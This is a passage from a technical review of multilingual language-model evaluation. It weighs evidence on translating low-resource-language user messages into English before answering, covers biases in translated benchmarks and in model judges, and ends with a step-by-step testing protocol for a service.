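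The figure also estimates how much accuracy a translation step loses, because a translate-first pipeline would give the model exactly this round-tripped English when the test item was in Chinese. With the accuracies of 0.90 and 0.30 assumed earlier, a loss of 2.2 points means that m, the chance that translation keeps what the answer depends on, is about 0.96.

A real Chinese message could fare better because it would be translated once instead of twice, or worse because it would not have begun as English. Lin and colleagues also excluded 28 of the 328 questions because their round-tripped versions shared too little wording with the originals. Two of these were history items whose Chinese and English versions were entirely different questions. Excluding those two was right, but a service can't exclude the messages that its translator handles badly.

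The scores for the MMMLU questions also allow a rough comparison of the two ways of handling the Chinese.

| Model | Original English | Chinese | Chinese translated into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.8% | 78.4% | 78.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 74.6% | 67.4% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 87.6% | 80.3% | 82.8% |

GPT-4o mini appears to gain almost 7 points from translation, and GPT-4o almost nothing. These gains are probably a little overstated, because the Chinese scores include questions that the English scores leave out. GPT-4o scores 3.4 points lower in Chinese than in clean English, but translation recovers only 0.5 of those points, so using the gap alone to estimate the benefit would also overstate it.

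### Why one correction would not work

Lin and colleagues' second comparison uses INCLUDE, which contains questions from Chinese exams. The three OpenAI models scored about the same on these native questions as on the translated ones. Two Chinese models did much better on the native questions: DeepSeek scored 84.5% on them and 76.7% on the translated test, while Alibaba's Qwen-Max scored 85.1% and 72.7%. A third Chinese model, GLM-4.5, scored 4 points higher on the translated test, though the difference could be due to chance.

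If natural Chinese explains those two large gaps, translated tests seriously underestimate how well DeepSeek and Qwen read their users' messages, and so overstate the benefit of translating those messages. But the tests cover different material. Chinese models may know more of what appears in Chinese exams, or the exam questions may be easier for them, so the gaps can't be subtracted from another test's results.

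To hold the content fixed, the team had DeepSeek rewrite 119 translated questions in more natural Chinese. Five models' scores rose by an average of 2.5 points (interval −1.7 to 7.1). Scores rose by 10.3 points on questions the team had marked as likely to contain traces of translation and fell by 1.5 points on those it considered least affected.

Some of that contrast comes from how the questions were selected. The first group were questions that all three OpenAI models had answered correctly in English but at least one had missed in Chinese. The models would probably get some of those right on a second attempt, whatever the wording. All three had answered the second group correctly in both languages, so their scores there could not rise. Asking both groups again in an equally awkward Chinese version would have shown how much of the difference came from selection.

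The results also depended on small details. An early version of the experiment seemed to show that English-centred and Chinese models responded differently to the rewriting, but the difference disappeared once the team fixed an error that had printed each option's letter twice. Two people checked 50 of the rewrites and agreed that 46 were sound. On those 46, the average gain was only 0.9 points.

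Lin and colleagues therefore reject using a single figure to correct scores on translated tests. The estimated distortion varies with the question, the model and the method, and none of the methods separates helpful traces of English from every other difference. Taking two points off every score would correct some results and make others less accurate. The study covers only Chinese, so it gives no reason to apply the same figure to Swahili.

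### When a translated test predicts a native one

A translated test could get every model's score wrong and still rank the models correctly. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) examined this in five Nordic and Baltic languages. They paired DeepL translations of MMLU with seven sets of questions written in the local language, and ran 29 models on each pair.

Strong models tend to do well on everything, so agreement between two tests may show little about either. The team therefore first predicted each model's native score from its size s and its BeleBele score b in that language, then added its translated MMLU score x:

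native score = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub>·log(s) + β<sub>2</sub>·b + β<sub>3</sub>·x.

If x improves the prediction, the translated test contains information that size and general reading skill do not. The table shows how much adding x increased the share of variation in native scores that the formula explained. Rank agreement runs from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (identical orders).

| Native test | Rank agreement | Extra variation explained | Evidence that x helps |
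|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish university entrance and professional exams | 0.89 | 12.8 points | Robust |
| Lithuanian exams | 0.87 | 7.6 points | Robust |
| Norwegian broadcaster's quizzes | 0.85 | 4.1 points | Robust |
| Estonian school exams | 0.88 | 2.4 points | Robust |
| Estonian questions from INCLUDE | 0.72 | 5.9 points | Marginal |
| Danish citizenship and residence tests | 0.82 | 0.9 points | Marginal |
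| Facts about Sweden | 0.51 | 3.5 points | None |

The evidence counts as robust only if it still holds when any one family of models is left out. A rank agreement of 0.89 means that the two tests put about 19 in 20 pairs of models in the same order, while 0.51 means that they do so for about three in four.

Translated MMLU predicted native test scores best when the native test covered similar school and university subjects. It added no reliable information about which models knew facts about Sweden, but the Swedish test was also the only one without listed answer options, so its format may explain part of the result. Local content does not always prevent prediction, because translated MMLU did help predict scores on the Norwegian quizzes, which cover the country's culture and news. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) found a broader weakness in translated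 tests, which matched local people's judgments less closely (0.47) than native tests did (0.68).

A developer can reasonably use translated MMLU to shortlist models for a Swedish study assistant. But Thellmann and colleagues did not test whether translating messages into English first would help, and a test can rank two models correctly while overstating how much translation helps both.

The decision to translate also depends on comparing languages, and translated tests are less reliable for that than for ranking models. Hupkes and Bogoychev gave models local questions in 30 languages and, separately, questions translated from English. The models ranked the same on both sets, but GPT-4o's scores in individual languages differed by up to 22 points, in either direction. A developer who used only the translated questions to choose which languages to translate could pick the wrong ones.

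### Native questions, with and without translation

A few studies have tested models on natively written questions with and without translating them into English. *MultiNRC* contains 1,055 reasoning questions by speakers of French, Spanish and Chinese. One asks for flight dates that would allow two full weekends in Cancún around a local holiday. Fourteen models averaged 31.5% when they answered in the original language and 30.4% when they translated the question into English first. Ten of the 14 did worse when they translated first, including the best model, o3-pro, which fell from 49.0% to 41.7%.

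An average loss of one point is small, given that nearly half the questions involve wordplay or rules of the language, where translation is likely to fail. All three languages also have plenty of training data. The result supports answering without translation in those languages but provides little evidence about Yoruba.

Fabbri and colleagues also had people write English versions of the questions about culture and mathematics. The English versions raised average mathematics scores by 19.1 points for Spanish, 12.5 for Chinese and 1.0 for French. They changed average scores on the cultural questions by 5 points or less. The translators kept the logic of each question rather than its exact wording, which an automatic translator may not do. The team had kept only questions that at least three of five models failed in the original language. This lowers the original-language scores and would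 make almost any second version look better.

*MultiLoKo*, Hupkes and Bogoychev's test, covers more languages. Human translation into English lowered scores for most of them. Nearly all the exceptions were languages in which the models did very badly without translation, but the models handled Hindi reasonably well and still did better in English. Bengali ranked 26th easiest when the questions were in their original languages and 4th easiest when they were in English, which suggests that the models struggled with the language more than with the facts. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may read Bengali much better.

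School exams provide some evidence in favour of translating. Liu and colleagues tested Llama 2, an older model trained mostly on English, on exam questions from *M3Exam*, by Zhang, Aljunied and colleagues (2023), and translation raised its scores in every language. These questions were not translated from English, so the gains did not come from restoring English originals.

The PaLM 2 results from Intrator and colleagues do not fit the suspicion well either. Translation lowered the large model's score by 7.2 points on XQuAD, which was originally written in English, but by only 2.0 on TyDiQA-GP, whose questions people wrote separately in each language. If English origins had been the main influence, translation should have done better on XQuAD than on TyDiQA-GP. But the tests cover different languages, and the scoring may have penalised translation more in one than in the other.

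### Which gains are large enough to survive

Small gains from translating are doubtful. When the instructions were always in English, Wu and colleagues' model gained only one or two points from translating Global-MMLU questions in Sinhala and Swahili. A distortion like the 1.2 points in Artetxe and colleagues' Spanish comparison could account for most of that gain. The larger headline gains in Wu and colleagues' paper came mainly from the English instructions.

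Qwen3-4B's gain in Swahili is much more likely to hold for real messages. Its school mathematics score rose from 29.3% to 85.3% when GPT-4.1 translated the questions, compared with 96.5% on the English originals. If the model got every mistranslated question wrong, GPT-4.1 mistranslated only about 12% of the questions. It would need to mistranslate about 70% of real Swahili questions before translation stopped helping. Real messages may be harder to translate than mathematics problems, but GPT-4.1 probably wouldn't mistranslate that many.

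Translation raised the large PaLM 2 model's BeleBele scores by 8 points in Lingala and 11 in Bambara. These gains are several times the distortion found in Spanish, so translation probably helped that model. The true size of the gains is uncertain because nobody has measured the distortion in either language. A translator trained on little Lingala may do much worse with a Lingala speaker's own phrasing than with text translated from English.

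If tests translated from English favour translation, some results against translation become stronger evidence. The large PaLM 2 model scored 9 points higher in Zulu without translation, even though the translator had an English original to restore. The gap might be wider for messages that Zulu speakers wrote themselves. It might also be narrower, since translated Zulu may be easier for the model to read directly.

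### The experiment that would settle it

None of these studies both compares direct inference with a full translation pipeline on a current model, using messages that speakers of low-resource languages wrote for their own purposes, and has speakers of those languages judge the answers. Liu and colleagues' test on ShareGPT requests comes closest, but it used models from 2023 and had GPT-4o judge the answers.

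In such an experiment, speakers of Yoruba, Sinhala and Lingala could write the questions they would actually send to a farm or health service, without seeing an English example. The same model would answer each message twice under the same English instructions, once from the original and once from a machine translation. The service's own translator would translate the message into English and the answer back. Judges who speak the language would then check both answers against the original message, without knowing which one came from the translation.

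A second set of questions on the same topics, written in English and translated into each language, would go through the same steps. If translating into English helped more on that set than on the native messages, the difference would estimate how much tests translated from English overstate the benefit in that language. Matching the topics would avoid the main weakness of comparing MMMLU with INCLUDE, which is that they cover different topics.

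If exactly one of the two answers was correct for one message in ten, the sample would need about 1,000 messages per language to measure the difference in accuracy to within two percentage points. About 150 would be enough to measure it to within five.

Some material already exists for a cheaper first version. Cohere Labs' *NILEAGI-SUB* has 2,569 Swahili school questions with answer keys, and eight models have been tested on them with Swahili or other prompts suited to each model. *MultiLoKo* includes both human and Google Translate English versions of its native questions, and its languages include Khmer. Neither set resembles a worried parent's message to a clinic, but both would show whether a real translator still helps when the questions have no English original to recover.

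## How to compare answer quality across languages fairly

An experiment with native messages can show whether translating them into English first or answering them directly gives better answers in one language. A service usually has to decide for several languages at once, so its choice also depends on what its developers count as a good answer and how they combine scores across languages.

### The model alone or the whole service

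A score for Swahili can describe the model alone or the model with its translator. Suppose that translation into English keeps what matters in 92% of Swahili messages and the model answers 90% of those correctly. The return translation preserves 93% of the correct answers, and the marking program recognises 95% of the good answers that remain. If a failure at any stage spoils the answer, the score is

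0.92 × 0.90 × 0.93 × 0.95 ≈ 0.73.

The model's own accuracy is 90%, but users get a good answer only 77% of the time. Marking errors lower the score without affecting users. A developer choosing between models needs the 90% figure, while one deciding whether to translate needs to compare the 77% with how often users get a good answer from direct inference.

The overall score doesn't show which step failed, but replacing one step at a time does. If a human translation of the incoming messages raises the score from 73% to nearly 80%, the service's translator caused nearly seven points of the loss.

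Sometimes errors in the test distort the comparison. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* reports that in the Icelandic version of BeleBele, the correct answer to one question is the country Turkey, but the option reads *kalkúnn*, the word for the bird. A model that reads Icelandic well might reject that option, while translation into English would restore the right answer by accident. Annotators also checked samples from two machine-translated Icelandic versions of the same science test. They judged 20% of the sampled items valid in one version and 55% in the other, so a model's score could depend heavily on which version a developer used.

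### Equal questions or local ones

Giving every language the same questions keeps the difficulty roughly equal. But someone has to write those questions, usually in English, and this favours users whose lives resemble the writer's. Local questions are closer to what people ask, but they make languages hard to compare. Skorobogat and colleagues point out that a test might ask about driving licences in German and something else in French, so a gap between the two languages could come from the topic.

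Differences in difficulty between messages in different languages matter less when deciding whether to translate. A developer can answer the same Swahili messages with and without translation and compare the results, even if the Hindi messages are easier. The messages need to be equally difficult only when comparing the quality of the answers that Swahili and Hindi speakers get.

### An average that hides a loss

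Let w<sub>L</sub> be the share of a service's messages in language L, q<sub>L</sub> the share of those messages that get a good answer, and K the number of languages. A developer could judge a change by any of these standards:

- the message average, Σ w<sub>L</sub>·q<sub>L</sub>
- the language average, (1/K)·Σ q<sub>L</sub>
- the worst-served language, min q<sub>L</sub>
- no language worse off, meaning that q<sub>L</sub> falls in none of them.

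They can give different answers, as in this invented example.

| Language | Messages a week | Good answers, original message | Good answers, translated message | Change in number of good answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 500 | 70% | 80% | +50 |
| Hindi | 400 | 75% | 80% | +20 |
| Bhojpuri | 100 | 55% | 40% | −15 |
| All messages | 1,000 | 70.5% | 76.0% | +55 |

Translation raises the average score across all messages by 5.5 points. The average across languages stays at 66.7%, and the score of the worst-served language falls from 55% to 40%. The message average favours speakers of the larger languages. The language average gives each Bhojpuri message five times the weight of a Swahili one. Judging only by the worst-served language protects small groups, but worse answers for a language with ten users could then block a change that helps thousands.

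Here the service can avoid the conflict by translating Swahili and Hindi but not Bhojpuri. That gives good answers to 77.5% of messages and doesn't make answers worse in any language. It works only if the service can tell Bhojpuri from Hindi, a much larger related language. If it labels both as Hindi, their combined row shows a rise from 71% to 72%, and the developer can't see that answers to Bhojpuri messages got worse.

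A smaller gap between languages is a poor goal on its own, because a service can reach it by giving Hindi speakers worse answers.

### Unreadable answers and judging in English

Counting unreadable answers as wrong is fairer than leaving them out, because a user who receives one has no answer. Suppose that 100 Yoruba messages get 56 good answers, 24 bad ones and 20 that are blank, garbled or in the wrong language. Leaving out the unreadable answers gives a score of 70%, and counting them as wrong gives 56%. Leaving them out favours whichever route produces more of them. The developer should still check the answers that a marking program rejects, since a formatting fault like the one that probably lowered the Korean scores would not matter to a user.

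Developers who can't read Yoruba may want to judge answers in English. If they judge the pipeline's English draft, they will miss any damage done by translating it back into Yoruba. If they translate the final answers into English, that can add errors or hide awkward or impolite wording.

*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compares a model's judgments of the same answers in the original language and in English. The judgments were similar for high- and mid-resource languages. For Zulu answers, judging in English made the answers seem more willing to restrict rights and produced more extreme ratings. The comparison doesn't establish which Zulu ratings were right, but a developer who judged only in English would miss the difference.

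### How well test scores match people's ratings

A test is more useful if the models that score well on it are also the ones people prefer. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* compares test scores with ratings from Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two models' answers. Its best-known result is a correlation of 0.68 for localised tests and 0.47 for translated ones.

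The result comes only from a comparison of 30 models in Chinese, not from the 2,000 tests in the survey. The localised test is CMMLU, which uses Chinese exam questions, and the translated one is MMLU. With 30 models, a measured correlation of 0.47 could reflect a true correlation anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7. Global-MMLU, which uses translations partly corrected by people, had a correlation of only 0.49.

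Translated tests of other subjects had higher correlations. The school mathematics problems from Shi and colleagues had correlations of 0.71 to 0.86 across five languages, and their correlation for Chinese was higher than CMMLU's. Machine-translated science questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, but XQuAD's questions about a passage had correlations of only 0.11 to 0.30. Subject and format therefore seem to matter at least as much as whether a test is translated.

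For mathematics, Skorobogat and colleagues found almost no match. They instead propose scoring round-trip translations of English texts with MQM. The judge model, Grok 4.1 Fast, deducts 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, and a text passes if it scores at least 80. They compared each model's pass rate in seven languages with its LMArena rating.

| Test | Rank correlation with user ratings |
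|---|---|
| Round-trip translation | 0.94 |
| MT-AIME24, competition mathematics | −0.09 |
| INCLUDE, regional knowledge | −0.26 |

These figures rest on six model variants: Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Qwen3-235B, each with and without a reasoning mode. For six models without ties, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / 210,

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. A value of 0.94 means that Σd² is 2, so the two rankings were identical except that one pair of neighbours had swapped places. Chance would produce a match at least this good 6 times in 720, or 0.8% of the time. But if one model had moved from first place to last in otherwise identical rankings, ρ would have been 0.14. The two negative values are too close to zero to show that better test scores go with worse ratings.

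The choice of models probably explains why the mathematics results disagree. Thirty models of very different strength tend to rank in a similar order on almost any test. Skorobogat and colleagues chose models of similar strength. The reasoning mode raised these models' competition mathematics scores by more than 20 points, but users did not like them more.

Round-trip translation looks promising for choosing a model, but all seven languages in the comparison have plenty of training data, and none is African. The method also doesn't test whether an answer is correct or useful. In the team's larger test, which passes each text through four languages before returning it to English, 61.5% of texts that tested basic meaning passed on average, but only 30.8% of informal ones did, so chat messages may also do poorly.

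People's requests also differ from the tasks in most tests. *The Bitter Lesson* classified 10,000 chatbot requests in each of six languages and found that 30% to 45% were for help with writing and 3% to 7% were for mathematics. Two-thirds of the studies it surveyed used only tasks such as classification or multiple choice.

### Whether model judges favour English

Written answers need a judge, and developers often use a language model because it is quick and cheap. If the model favours English or English-like text, it could bias the comparison between translating messages into English first and answering them directly in the user's language.

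Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, had seven models act as judges, choosing between a right and a wrong answer to exam questions in 15 languages. They measured a judge's preference for English as its accuracy when the right answer was in English minus its accuracy when the right answer was in the other language. Most judges favoured English answers when the question was in English. When the question was in the other language, the results were split, with Aya-Expanse-32B almost always favouring English and M-Prometheus-14B almost always favouring the other language.

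A service's two routes should both end in the user's language, so judges' accuracy within a language matters more. It was highest in European languages and lowest in Swahili and Yoruba, where some judges did little better than guess. Such a judge makes the routes look more alike than they are. If a judge picks the better answer with probability a, whichever route it came from, then

observed margin = (2a − 1) × true margin.

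Suppose Yoruba speakers prefer, 65% of the time, the answer a model gives when their message is first translated into English, and prefer the answer it gives to the original Yoruba the other 35%, a margin of 30 points. A judge that picks the answer the speakers prefer 60% of the time would show a margin of 6 points.

Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, found a similar weakness in Chinese but no preference for English. Four judges compared 419 pairs of answers in English and in Chinese translation. Between 11% and 14% of their verdicts changed with the language, and all four were most accurate in English. When Yin showed them a good answer in English beside its Chinese translation, they called it a tie 82% to 98% of the time and otherwise chose the Chinese version more often. A model had written the Chinese versions, so the judges may have preferred machine-translated text rather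 than Chinese.

That preference is the subject of Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*. They gave GPT-4o pairs of texts in 30 languages, one by a person and one that a machine had translated out of the language and back. GPT-4o judged each pair in both orders, and the team kept only the verdicts that stayed the same. Their measure of bias is

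bias = consistent verdicts for the machine version / all consistent verdicts.

A judge that is consistent on 160 pairs and picks the machine version in 64 of them has a bias of 0.40. GPT-4o showed little bias in high-resource languages and much more in low-resource ones. The judge also tended to prefer versions whose internal representation was closer to English and whose wording was easier to predict from an English translation.

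This could favour a translate-first pipeline, because its answers are translated from English. The size of the advantage is unknown, because translate-first and direct inference both produce machine-written text. The experiment doesn't compare translations with native writing either, because its human texts came from BeleBele, which people had translated from English. Zhang and colleagues trained a judge to separate meaning from these signs of translation. On one set of tests, its bias was 0.08, compared with 0.25 after ordinary training.

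Comparisons of model judges with people give mixed results. In *IndicSafe* (2026), 18 bilingual annotators reviewed 3,000 answers, and GPT-4o's safety labels agreed with theirs fairly well (0.63, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Model judges seem less reliable on facts and culture. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), which covers Indian languages, they picked a winner in 87% of cases where both answers contained invented facts, while people did so in 53%. In *DIWALI* (2025), model judges rated adaptations of texts for Indian readers 0.5 to 2.5 points higher for cultural relevance than Indian annotators did, perhaps because the models gave too much credit for simply changing the names.

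Researchers often skip these checks where they matter most. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews 33 papers. In eight of them, researchers never compared their judge with human judgments or known answers, and three of those eight involved text in low-resource languages such as Nepali and Yoruba. In others, researchers checked the judge only in English and then used it for other languages.

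### What developers test now

Tests still cover most languages thinly. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 collections of tests, containing 242 datasets in 219 languages. When each language in each dataset is counted separately, 56% of the material was translated from English, 36% was native and 8% was partly adapted. The ten languages with the most resources had tests for a median of 14 kinds of task, while the 160 with the fewest typically had tests for one to three, mostly translation and classification.

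Some well-known tests have probably also leaked into training data. Uppadhyay and colleagues asked seven models to pick out a question's original wording from among altered versions, a task where guessing would succeed 20% of the time. For the school mathematics problems, the models succeeded 44% of the time in English and 30% in other languages. Translating a test question back into its original English could therefore help a model recall the answer.

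Developers reported no multilingual test results for 35% of 23 recent model releases, and they reported safety tests in several languages for only four. Uppadhyay and colleagues call for tests of whole products and their effects on users, because a model's score doesn't measure how a service works in practice.

### A protocol for one service

A service can run such a test itself.

1. Collect about 400 real messages in each language, with permission and without personal details. Take the same number from small languages as from large ones. Keep the misspellings, mixed languages and Latin-letter Hindi, and record the language and script of each message. If the service is new, ask speakers to write what they would send, without showing them English examples.

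2. Agree on the standards with local people before seeing any answers. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) describes a health test in India in which users and civil society groups helped decide what to test and how to score it. National AI safety institutes took a more central approach in the joint exercise behind *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), Kenya's team rated the Swahili answers and wrote the Swahili analysis but did not choose the models or define the measures.

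3. Answer every message by both routes, with the same model and the same English instructions. Carry both through to the text the user would read, and save the English versions for later.

4. Have two speakers of the language rate each pair of answers against the original message, in random order and without knowing the routes. They decide whether each answer is clear, suitably polite and good enough to act on. A farming or medical expert checks the facts, since a fluent speaker may not know the right dose. At three minutes a pair, two raters need about 40 hours in total for each language. Count blank, garbled and wrong-language answers as failures.

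5. Compare the routes within each language. Let n be the number of messages, b the number that only the translated route answered well, and c the number that only direct inference answered well. The gain from translating is (b − c)/n, with a 95% margin of about

 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

Suppose a service tests 400 questions both ways, and 52 are answered correctly only with translation and 28 only without it. The gain from translating is 6 points, with a 95% margin of error of 4.3, so translating probably helps. If the counts are 30 and 26, the gain is 1 point, with a margin of 3.7, and the service might as well choose the simpler route. When ten languages are tested and translation makes no real difference in any of them, there is still a 40% chance that at least one will appear to show a difference, so a surprising result is worth checking on a second sample.

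6. Count dangerous errors separately. Even if none appear in 400 answers, the true rate could be as high as 0.75%. Add messages that contain doses, dates and negatives, where a small translation error does the most harm, and score them apart from the rest.

7. Use a model judge for further tests only in languages where its verdicts match the raters'. Show it each pair in both orders, and check whether it chooses the translated route more often than they do. The institutes' follow-up exercise, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), used two model judges and had human annotators check their verdicts.

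8. Publish the results for each language beside any average, with the number of messages and raters. For a language that does badly by both routes, give the model a human translation of some failed messages to find out whether the translator or the model needs replacing.

The service should keep the messages private so that they don't end up in training data, and repeat the test whenever it changes its model or translator.
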